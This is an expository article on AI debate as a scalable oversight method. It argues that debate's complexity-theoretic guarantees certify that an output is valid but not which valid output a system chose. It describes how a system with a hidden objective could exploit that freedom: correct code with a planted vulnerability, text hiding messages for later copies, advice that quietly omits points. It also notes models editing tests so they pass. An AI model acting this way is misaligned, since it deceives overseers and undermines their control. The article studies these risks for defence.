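# Verifying claims versus generating solutions: why debate's complexity-theoretic guarantees do not cover benign search

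## Yes/no questions, search tasks and AI debate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Two capable systems argue about a claim, each trying to expose the other's errors, and a weaker judge decides which has won. Researchers in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, have proved that under certain assumptions such a judge can reach the right verdict on questions far beyond its own ability. Their theorems concern claims, which are true or false, but much of what people ask of AI systems has a different form. For example, "does this program meet its specification?" is a question about whether a claim is true, whereas "write a program that meets this specification" is a request for a solution.

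The question has exactly one right answer, yes or no. Complexity theorists call such a task a decision problem, and they write the correct answer for each input x as L(x) = 1 for yes and L(x) = 0 for no. In the programming case, x is the program together with its specification. An input can be anything expressible as a string of bits, so the claim being checked can be about a legal contract as well as about numbers.

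The request is a search task whose input x is the specification alone. The relation R(x, y) holds when the program y meets the specification x, and the valid set V(x) contains every such y. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which an algorithm solves a search problem if, on input x, it outputs some y for which R(x, y) holds or correctly reports that none exists. Every member of V(x) counts as a full solution, and the definition does not rank them.

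Suppose a program must sort job applicants by test score, and the specification doesn't define how to order ties. A valid program could leave tied applicants in the order they applied or list them alphabetically. Valid programs will also differ in their sorting method, variable names and comments. If a program involves forty independent choices, each between two equally correct options, it has 2^40 valid versions, more than a trillion. In its alignment team's May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote that it expects the set of valid solutions to any open-ended task, such as coding or research advice, to be exponential in the length of the input. The arithmetic of independent choices makes this expectation reasonable, though it is not a theorem. Anything about an output that the correctness requirement does not determine, such as the order of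 tied applicants, is a free choice, also called a free parameter in the literature.

Every search task raises yes/no questions, such as whether V(x) has any members and whether a particular y belongs to V(x). The second is the question about the finished program, and debate can address questions of this kind.

### Provers, verifiers and three classes of problem

Complexity theory sorts decision problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Testing whether a number is prime is in P. The class NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. One problem in NP is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical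 formula makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment may take very long, but anyone who has one can check it by substituting it into the formula.

PSPACE is wider and contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, gives as examples perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns and counting all the primes of up to n bits. A machine can count the primes by checking the 2^n candidates one at a time, remembering only the current candidate and the running total, but for large n it would not finish in any reasonable time. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most theorists believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

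The theory needs two parties because something has to produce the certificate. The prover is a capable, untrusted system that proposes an answer and defends it. The verifier is a limited party, usually a polynomial-time algorithm with access to random numbers, that accepts or rejects. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, state two properties that the protocol between them must have. Completeness means that for any true claim, some prover can make the verifier accept with high probability. Soundness means that for any false claim, no prover can make the verifier accept with more than a small stated probability. In their definition both error probabilities are at most one third, and repeating the protocol can make them arbitrarily small.

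Their example shows how a verifier can check a claim that has no known certificate. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and the claim is that two given graphs differ in structure, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs differ in structure, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they have the same structure, the copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess, with an even chance of being right. A prover defending a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of answering correctly in all of twenty independent rounds.

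Debate adds a second prover, and its literature usually calls the verifier the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) adapts the two properties to this setting. When the true answer is yes, the honest prover arguing for yes must win with probability at least c against every possible opponent. When the true answer is no, the honest prover arguing for no must keep the probability that the judge accepts to at most s, again against every opponent. Here c is above one half and s is below it. A theorem that establishes both properties for a class of problems guarantees correctness in the sense that, under its assumptions, an answer the judge accepts is true, except with the stated probability of error.

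### Finding can be easier than checking

The class NP encourages the idea that checking is always the easy part and finding the hard part. Often this is so, but it is not a law. Anagnostides and colleagues give a simple counterexample. The task "write a program that eventually stops" is trivial, since a program that stops at once will do. Deciding whether an arbitrary submitted program eventually stops is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. (Many authors hide such cases by building efficient checking into the very definition of the search problems that they study; Anagnostides and colleagues return to an older definition that does not.)

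Their main subject provides a less artificial example. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. A perfect equilibrium is, roughly, a Nash equilibrium that survives when every player has a tiny chance of playing any action by accident. In a potential game, whenever one player changes strategy, a single function shared by all the players rises or falls by exactly what that player gains or loses. The simplest potential games are those in which all players receive the same payoff. With a fixed number of players and the payoffs written out in a table, finding a perfect equilibrium of such a game is easy, because one can allow for the small mistakes and then take the largest entry in the table. Yet Anagnostides and colleagues prove that verifying whether a proposed combination of strategies is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard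 (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even with three players whose interests are identical.

These findings are consistent because the searcher may look for the one equilibrium that is easy to recognise, while the checker must deal with whatever combination is submitted. An overseer who lets an untrusted system choose the output may therefore also be letting it choose how hard that output is to check. The hardness result concerns the worst case, though, and many submitted outputs will be easy to check.

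### Why overseers want debate

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good outputs, which requires someone or something to tell which outputs are good. Irving and colleagues divide tasks into levels of difficulty that follow the classes above. People can do some tasks themselves, so they can demonstrate them. There are other tasks that people cannot do but whose results they can judge, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot; this resembles NP. At the hardest level, people cannot judge the results either, because the flaws are too subtle to spot or because a claim that there is a flaw may itself be flawed. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of research problems the institute would like to see solved, describes the aim as correctly rewarding the behaviour that people intend even where they cannot efficiently judge it. This is usually called scalable oversight.

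Drafting a legal contract is one such task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a single character can matter a great deal in a contract or a law, and that companies and governments have lost millions through misplaced commas. Training a system to draft such documents would ideally involve checking every passage, but having experts read a whole contract for one training example would be prohibitively expensive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. Such a project involves many decisions with several plausible options each, and requirements that nobody thinks to write down, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then presenting the most surprising. Automatic tests are a poor substitute for judgement in such work. They can fail even in programming,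 where systems trained in slightly misconfigured environments often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass.

Debate is meant to let a judge decide a question without reviewing every relevant argument. In the original zero-sum game, two systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. At the end, the judge decides who said the most useful true things. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need a full list of considerations, because a system that knows of a better argument has an incentive to present it. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game,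 which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. They also prove that, with optimal play, debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

Drafting a contract and carrying out a research project are search tasks, but the theorem is about decision problems. The holiday example obscures this difference because it assumes the judge can rank any two destinations, so a better proposal always defeats a worse one. A pass/fail requirement provides no such ranking. A debate can then establish that the contract is valid, but many other contracts would have been valid too.

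### The exploitable search problem

Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, describe how an untrustworthy system could use this freedom. On tasks with many correct solutions, it could choose correct ones that cause harm, such as code that meets its specification but opens the way for a later attack, or text that carries a concealed message for a later copy of the system. In their main example, someone asks an AI system which experiments to run first, and the system gives sound advice but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. They call this the exploitable search problem and place it in a low-stakes setting, where no single bad output is catastrophic and only the accumulated effect of many matters. One omission does a research group little harm, but the same slant in several hundred consultations could keep the group away from a whole line of inquiry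 without any single piece of advice looking wrong. A hidden objective is an aim that such a system pursues through its choice among correct outputs, without its overseer knowing. A search task is exploitable when a system can serve a hidden objective on it while losing little or no reward.

A reader of the post objected to the example. Advice that mentions the overlooked point is better, so an overseer who compared the two answers side by side would reward the fuller one, provided the overseer could recognise the point once somebody had raised it. On this view the system is merely underperforming, which is known as sandbagging, and better training can correct it. Pfau and Irving, however, had reserved that word for poor performance against a well-defined reward, and their adviser still scores highly. A reply in the same discussion added that comparison would not help if the harmful answer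 is easy for the system to find but an argument that exposes it is hard to find, or if the harm is spread over many steps and the overseer sees only a few at a time. The objection seems right about the easy version of the case, in which a critic could name the omission and the judge would understand. In the reader's preferred example, which avoids this difficulty, the system does well on everything that anyone can check but also very subtly pursues a side objective, for instance by adding a security vulnerability to otherwise good code.

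An overseer therefore wants more from a search task than a valid output. Benign search means finding a valid output whose selection serves no hidden objective. This condition concerns how the system chose its output y, so two systems could produce identical programs even though only one of them searched benignly. A correctness guarantee shows only that y belongs to V(x), the set of valid outputs. When V(x) contains more than one output, the guarantee does not show why the system chose y over the others.

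## What the debate theorems prove about a yes/no claim

### Optimal play and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues based their theorem on a resemblance between a debate and a logical formula that alternates "there is" with "for every". Suppose a, b and c can each be 0 or 1, and the claim under debate is that there is an a such that, for every b, there is a c for which at least one of a and b is 1, and b and c differ. Alice argues that the claim is true and picks a and c, the "there is" variables. Bob argues that it is false and picks b, the "for every" variable. They choose in the order the variables appear. Because the claim is true, Alice can win whatever Bob picks. She sets a to 1, Bob chooses b, and she gives c the opposite value to b. The judge substitutes the three values into the condition, finds that it holds, and declares Alice the winner.

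The claim becomes false if its order changes to "there are an a and a c such that, for every b, the same condition holds." Alice must now fix c before Bob chooses b, and Bob wins by setting b equal to c. In either game the judge checks one combination of values out of eight. With a hundred variables there would be 2^100 combinations, and the judge would still check only one. The outcome is reliable only if each player makes the best moves available, which is what the theorem means by optimal play.

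The general result replaces the condition on a, b and c with any check that a polynomial-time judge can carry out. If only Alice moves, her move is a certificate, and the debate decides problems in NP. If Bob can then reply, the judge must accept her certificate whatever he says for her to win, and the debate can decide problems believed to lie outside NP. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate covers all of PSPACE, because a textbook theorem reduces every PSPACE problem to an alternating formula of this kind. So for every decision problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length yields L(x).

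Counting primes shows how much computation the theorem requires of the players. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^100. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong, and Bob names a wrong one. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After a hundred halvings a single number remains, and the judge, who has so far only added and subtracted, tests whether it is prime. But Bob can name a wrong half only if he knows the correct counts, and the first two halves contain 2^99 numbers each. The theorem therefore assumes that both players have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

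### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which weakens the honest side in particular. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described structured debates, many about physics problems, with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

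The standard example comes from cryptography. Let N be the product of two very large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that N is not prime, but it doesn't find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one. A dishonest Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten intervals and asserts, for each interval, that it contains no factor of N. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one assertion is false, but he would have to factor N to know which one. If he guesses and picks an interval that contains no factor, he attacks a true statement and loses.

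Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that testing for primality is far easier than factoring. The arguments in their physics debates were harder to dismiss. The dishonest debater would pick a relevant sub-claim substantial enough to support the answer being defended. The sub-claim would probably be true if the answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After many repetitions, the debater was either defending something true or had accumulated enough false premises to support almost any conclusion.

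Honest arguments were also long, so length is not a reliable sign of dishonesty. Some had reached about thirty steps with less than half of the argument written out. At the end of such a debate, one side says that a flaw is too unlikely to matter and the other says that there is probably a flaw somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is dishonest.

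Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can be trusted only on claims in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier that may use random numbers. They had hoped for a much larger class. Earlier work on debate with unlimited players had reached PSPACE and beyond, but with limited players the judge could rely only on arguments that were short enough to check or that stayed valid unless they contained many errors. Later protocols have used both kinds of argument.

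### Writing the whole argument out

The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues takes the first route. Their 2023 paper treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes/no question but whose workings nobody can inspect. A known theorem shows that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE claim, but the method needs an explicit description of the whole computation, so it fails when some steps query the oracle. Two competing provers can overcome this difficulty.

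*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same work, illustrates the protocol with a literature review on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's plan is to find the studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, and run a specified statistical analysis on the rest. Deciding whether a study is clearly flawed requires human judgment. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including her prediction of what a human expert would say about each study. Bob reads this transcript and points to one step he considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, consulting a human if necessary, and decides the debate on it.

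For a computation that takes T steps, the theorem for this protocol states that the honest debater needs only slightly more work, on the order of T log T steps. The judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however large T is. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Bob never faces an obfuscated argument because everything is stated, so he can repeat each step and see where Alice departed from the plan. A companion theorem covers the case where Alice also devises the plan and argues that it is sound, and a more elaborate version allows for human answers that vary at random.

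In exchange, the theorems cover a narrower class of problems, those with computations that a person could have checked by reading the entire transcript, given enough time. An AI system may reach its answer by a much shorter route that no person can follow, for instance by using rules of thumb learned from vast amounts of data. If the version that people can check needs the square of the number of steps, a million-step computation becomes a trillion-step transcript, which Alice could not write out.

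*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the old problem returns if Alice writes only the short version and expands whichever step Bob disputes. Some steps may be questions that neither debater can answer. Alice can then answer them so that exactly one answer is false, and Bob cannot tell which step to dispute. He would have to expand all of them, so the short version would not reduce the work.

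### Estimating where a flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursive form but no longer requires Bob to locate the error. The protocol dates from 2025, and the 2026 version corrects its main theorem. Alice divides the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability of each. Alice then selects one sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves to that sub-claim, which Alice divides again, and the last round compares Bob's estimate with a human judgment. Alice earns a reward when Bob's estimates in successive rounds disagree, provided she predicted the direction of the disagreement. The rewards grow from round to round, so catching Bob in a late round outweighs any earlier losses.

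In the earlier example, one of ten intervals contains a factor that nobody can find. Bob gives each of Alice's ten assertions a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice selects is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same inside that interval, the error shrinks to about one point, and so does her reward. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick one of the ten and would usually have picked wrongly.

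Bob can also use this freedom to doubt everything a little to defeat some true arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs a hundred steps to be correct. If exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, each step has only a 1% chance of error, but the conclusion is certain to be false. The theorem therefore requires the honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are correlated, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each individual answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The hundred-step argument is only 100-stable. A conclusion drawn from the majority of a large literature, two thirds of which supports it, is 4-stable. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses the separate probability of error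 for each sub-claim.

The theorem has two halves. First, if Alice knows the answers to all the sub-claims and the division is ρ-stable, honest play earns her an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a d-round debate, against any opponent. Second, for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with not much more computing power than hers who holds her average reward close to that figure multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Only the first half requires stability. If the only arguments available for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety.

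They derive from this that once training has brought the two players to an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses the best reply to it, Alice's answer equals L(x) on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions. The guarantee is an average over questions, so her answer to any particular one may still be wrong. It also requires that Alice's knowledge and the stability of her arguments hold on almost every question. With ρ = 4, three rounds and a target of 95% correct answers, each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

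The second player, Bob, is also harder to obtain than the theorem may suggest. The size of the proof's Bob grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round, so ten sub-claims give a factor of about a billion. The proof constructs him with a procedure that consults the true answers at every step, which nobody could run in practice. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

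### How little the judge has to read

A human judge has limited time, and a transcript may be very long even when its steps are simple. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits read from the input and the transcript. It calls the smallest number that suffices for a problem the problem's debate query complexity.

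Their main device is easy to follow for a circuit, a network of simple two-input logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number and three bits: Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates.

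The same method extends to PSPACE. Alice and Bob first hold a full debate of the 2018 kind. Alice then writes out everything the judge would have computed from the transcript, and Bob names one mistake in that record. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input length n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so the problems a judge can decide this way by reading about log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE, if the class is widened to allow the judge one prepared reference text for each input length.

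No judge can do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of the input, at least log₂ n queries are necessary, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. The paper gives 20 as the approximate number of queries for inputs of this size, however hard the problem is, but the upper bound depends on the size of the judge's own checking procedure. If that procedure needs n² gates, the bound for a million-bit input is 43. Both numbers are small, but the theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether so few queries suffice when the debaters are limited.

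### Choosing a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues returned to debaters with limited computing power and replaced Bob's probability estimates with a simpler task. Their protocol handles the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate. Before it begins, all parties agree on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "the claim is true if most of the sub-claims are true", and on a limit ρ. Alice states her answer to the original claim, and each round then has three steps:

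1. Alice divides the current claim into q sub-claims and says which are true and which are false. If the agreed rule, applied to these answers, does not give the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob selects one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice must defend her answer to it in the next round.

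After d rounds, a human judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the human's and loses otherwise.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if they were all reversed together. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total of all the weights. Bob selects sub-claim i with probability t_i divided by that total.

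Suppose Alice is defending a false answer. Some of her answers to the sub-claims must be false, because correct answers would have produced the correct conclusion. Her false answers form a sensitive block, since correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. The block's weights therefore add up to at least 1, while the total over all sub-claims is at most ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in ρ chance of selecting a false answer, even if he has no idea which answers are false. If he selects one, Alice must defend it in the next round. Over d rounds the chances multiply, so a false claim loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever Alice does.

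Li and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 positive answers must be false. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, which makes every sensitive block weigh at least 1. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9, which is within a limit of ρ = 4. If the claim is false and Bob chooses one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false answer.

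With three rounds of this kind, a single run catches a lie at least 1 time in 64. The parties can repeat the debate with fresh random choices and reject the claim if Alice ever loses. After 293 runs, the chance of missing the lie is below 1%, since it is at most (63/64)^293. An exhaustive check would visit all 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom of the tree.

The saving depends heavily on how much error the argument tolerates. The table applies the same calculation to other ways of combining 99 sub-claims. Its last column gives ρ³. Over three rounds, a single run catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ³.

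| Rule and Alice's answers | Sensitivity ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most must be true; she says all 99 are | 1.98 | 8 |
| Most must be true; she says 66 are | 3.88 | 59 |
| Most must be true; she says 50 are | 50 | 125,000 |
| All must be true; she says all 99 are | 99 | 970,299 |

If 50 of 99 answers are positive, one false answer can overturn the conclusion. Bob would object that the sensitivity is above 4, and Alice would lose even if her claim were true. Li and colleagues defend this restriction as natural when the individual answers rest on fuzzy human judgments. It suits empirical questions, where evidence accumulates, much better than mathematical proofs, where every step has to be right.

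Honest play is now a dominant strategy for both sides. Alice always wins if the claim is true, she can answer every sub-claim, and her division stays within the limit. If the claim is false, Bob has one fixed procedure that works against every Alice, and repetition makes his success as likely as desired. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Bob's calculation can be harder than in the example, however. There can be up to 2^q sensitive blocks, and if the rule lacks the symmetry of a majority vote, he may have to solve a very large optimisation problem.

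Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgment as a black box. Their checker sees the entire tree of sub-claims and has an honest Bob's help, but may consult human judgment only m times. If every division in the tree has sensitivity of at least ρ, some set of answers at the bottom of the tree would reverse the original conclusion, and the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of examining any of them. A checker that must be right with probability 1 − ε therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d consultations. For three rounds of 66 against 33 and an error of 1%, that is 58, compared with the 293 runs above.

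This lower bound assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. It also counts Bob's own predictions of human judgment together with the judge's real consultations. For the same tree, doubly-efficient debate would need only one real consultation, but Bob would have to work through all 970,299 answers to decide what to dispute. Stability therefore mainly reduces the debaters' work, which makes the debate feasible when the tree is large.

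Protocols with one prover instead of two debaters still need stability. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct single-prover protocols for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers change. They cite an impossibility proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan for the general case. If a result depends on every answer from an unpredictable black box, a verifier with one prover has to check every answer.

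### What the verdict depends on

All the protocols with a human in the final step assume that human judgments are reliable, or at least that their errors follow a known pattern. In the example of 99 papers, suppose that the human is wrong about 1 in 100 of the final questions, at random, and that Alice always answers truthfully. She would lose at least one of the 293 runs about 95% of the time, so rejecting her claim after a single loss would mean rejecting nearly every true claim. A more lenient rule could allow some losses, but a liar is only guaranteed to lose about 1 run in 64, which is not far above the 1 in 100 that a truthful Alice would lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) left open whether debate can work with an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly.

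The theorems also require that somebody can divide the claim into parts that lead to the right conclusion, that the honest debater can answer, and that people can eventually judge. For the two protocols that avoid obfuscation without writing out the whole argument, the division must also be stable. Nobody has yet characterised which practical problems allow such a division. The prover-estimator debate paper suggests that machine-checked proofs could settle the mathematical sub-claims, while debate could settle those that rest on noisy evidence.

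Finally, the theorems assume that the players play optimally or reach an equilibrium. This is where training should end up, but the theorems do not show that it gets there. In 2018, Irving and colleagues only hoped that self-play would find such an equilibrium and remain stable near it. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training easier, which is plausible because neither debater's best strategy depends on what the other does. Chen and colleagues object that debate in general needs two systems with the right incentives and comparable ability, one of them truthful. Prover-estimator debate allows a partial check, because training has failed if Alice's average reward is below a known threshold.

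Every theorem here concerns a decision problem, so the judge learns one bit. When these assumptions hold, the verdict equals L(x) with certainty, with high probability or on most questions, depending on the theorem. Doubly-efficient debate lets Alice start by producing her own plan, but the debate that follows still settles the yes/no question of whether that plan passes the agreed check.

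## Why a proof that an answer is valid does not settle which valid answer is given

To apply these theorems to generated work, an overseer has Alice write a program y for a specification x, then has the two debaters argue about whether R(x, y) holds. The input to this yes/no question is the pair (x, y), and Alice supplied y. Li and colleagues apply debate to their social science agent in the same way. Alice defends the paper and code she produced, and Bob looks for flaws in them.

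If the judge accepts, y is almost certainly in V(x), but any other member of V(x) could have won as well. Li and colleagues imagine Alice defending, among other things, the claim that a statistical modelling assumption is justified. Several assumptions may be justified for the same data, and they can lead to different results. Suppose the estimated effect of a training scheme on wages is 2% under one defensible model and 5% under another. Alice can win the debate with either model, so the debate does not determine which figure appears in the paper.

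A little arithmetic shows how this affects an untrustworthy Alice. Suppose she earns 1 point whenever the judge accepts, and the judge accepts every valid program with probability at least 99% and every invalid one with probability at most 1%. Suppose she also has a hidden objective that is worth at most 0.1 points to her. An invalid program would cost her at least 0.98 points in expected reward and gain her at most 0.1, so she never submits one. Between two valid programs, however, the expected reward differs by at most 0.01. She will choose the one that serves her hidden objective better whenever the advantage exceeds that amount. The correctness guarantee has done everything it promised, and the hidden objective has still selected the output. (Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, make the corresponding point about arguments, since a debater can often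 reach the same correct verdict by several routes.)

### Where the theory assumes a single right answer

The debate theorems avoid this difficulty because they are about a decision problem L, in which each input x has only one correct answer. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice announces a single bit, and once the judge knows it is correct, the other bit must be wrong.

These theorems treat outputs only as evidence for a claim. In the one-move debates of Irving and colleagues, that evidence is Alice's certificate. If four different certificates pass the judge's check, any of them proves the claim, and the theorem does not distinguish between them. But when someone has asked for a program, the certificate is the program they will use, so it matters which one Alice gives.

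Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, explicitly assume a single right answer. They study how debaters could learn a judge's standards from the judge's verdicts alone. Their introduction describes the goal broadly, with people's true preferences forming a function f that maps the current state of the world x to the desired action y. But their formal definition allows only two labels, 0 and 1, and requires that for every x the first debater can defend exactly one of them against every possible reply. That label is the truth the debaters have to learn, and they make a mistake whenever the first debater proposes the other one.

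For yes/no questions the requirement is harmless, because a claim and its negation cannot both be true. It fails when x calls for an action and more than one action is acceptable. Suppose a judge would approve either of two treatment plans for a patient. The first debater can defend either, so there is no single "desired action" to learn. Counting only plans outside V(x) as mistakes would repair the definition, but a debater could then choose freely between the two plans every time and still have a perfect record.

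Bob's role also changes. In a yes/no debate he argues for the opposite answer, but a program has no opposite. He can argue that Alice's program is invalid, which turns the debate back into a yes/no question about her program, or he can offer his own program, in which case the judge needs some way to compare the two.

### Building an output from yes/no questions

An overseer can also use yes/no questions to produce an output instead of checking one that Alice has chosen. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (Bodirsky and Guzmán-Pro, 2025) defines this kind of reduction in the standard way. Search reduces to decision for a relation R if a polynomial-time algorithm can find a valid output using an oracle that answers only questions of the form "does this input have a valid output?" Search reduces to decision for logical formulas because setting one variable to 0 or 1 leaves a shorter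 formula, and the algorithm can ask the oracle whether that formula still has a solution.

The formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)" has four solutions. If a is 0, then b must be 1 and c can be either value, which gives 010 and 011 when the values are written in the order a, b, c. If a is 1, then c must be 1 and b can be either value, which gives 101 and 111. A judge can find one of these solutions by building it one digit at a time, trying 0 before 1 and using debate to settle whether any solution begins with the digits chosen so far.

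| The judge's question | Correct answer | Digits fixed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution starting with 0? | Yes | 0 |
| Is there a solution starting with 00? | No | 01 |
| Is there a solution starting with 010? | Yes | 010 |

Correct answers to these questions force the output 010, so Alice has nothing to choose. Now suppose the judge instead asks Alice to submit a solution and then holds a debate about whether it satisfies the formula. She can submit any of the four solutions and win, which gives her log₂ 4 = 2 bits of choice. Both procedures rely on correct verdicts and produce a valid solution, but only the second lets Alice choose which one.

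Soundness has a different effect in the first procedure, because a wrong verdict can change which valid solution comes out. If Alice persuaded the judge that no solution starts with 0, the remaining questions would lead to 101, which is also a solution, so checking the finished output would reveal no error. To keep control of the choice, the judge must get every question right. With 1,000 questions and an error probability of one in a million for each, the chance of any error is at most 0.1%. An average guarantee, like the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove for prover-estimator debate, is much less useful here. If 95% of verdicts were correct and errors were independent, a run of 100 questions would be error-free only about 0.6% of the time.

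The order of the questions also affects which answer the judge reaches. A judge who tries 1 before 0 arrives at 111, and one who asks about b first, again trying 0 before 1, arrives at 101. The overseer therefore has to fix the order in advance, because letting Alice propose it would give her back some of the freedom the questions were meant to remove.

### Why the prefix questions are not beyond debate in principle

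A debate can be about any claim in the class that the theorem covers, so the judge may ask directly whether there is a valid output that begins with a given prefix. This is consistent with a result by Bellare and Goldwasser, cited by Bodirsky and Guzmán-Pro, that NP contains problems for which search does not reduce to decision, under a standard kind of assumption about doubly exponential running times. The oracle in that result can answer only whether an input has any valid output, not whether it has one with a given prefix.

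If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle this question whenever R is in PSPACE and the outputs have polynomial length. A machine can test the possible continuations of a prefix one at a time, just as it can count primes, so the prefix question is also in PSPACE. An output of n bits needs n such debates. The judge's reading time would not be a serious obstacle either, given the logarithmic bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved.

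A single debate could achieve the same result. Alice submits a solution and claims that it is the first valid one in alphabetical order, and Bob can refute her by presenting an earlier valid one. In the example, she would lose with 011, 101 or 111, because Bob would answer with 010. The debaters and the judge stay the same, but the claim changes from "this solution is valid" to "this is the first valid solution".

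The theorems are expressive enough to determine a unique output. But the overseer usually lets the prover choose the answer and then checks only whether it is valid, which leaves open which valid answer is given.

### Why a limited debater may be unable to answer them

Overseers have a good reason for this arrangement, because a capable system can often write a valid program but may not know which valid program comes first alphabetically. The early prefix questions are usually easy, since most sensible openings can be completed somehow. Later, the judge might ask whether a half-written program can still meet its specification within the 2,000 characters that remain. If it can, a debater who finds a way to finish it can prove this by showing the finished program. If it can't, an honest debater has to defend the claim that every possible ending fails.

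The protocol of Li and colleagues shows how hard such a claim can be to verify. Suppose 20 binary choices remain. Alice claims that no valid program begins with the current prefix, and supports this with two sub-claims, that none continues with 0 and that none continues with 1. Both must be true, so a false answer to either one overturns the conclusion, and this step has a sensitivity of 2. After 20 such rounds, the protocol guarantees only that a lying Alice loses with probability at least 1 in 2^20, or about 1 in a million. Dividing the claim into all 1,048,576 endings at once gives the same figure. The protocol also requires an honest Alice to know the correct answer to each sub-claim she meets, which may be as hard as searching the endings.

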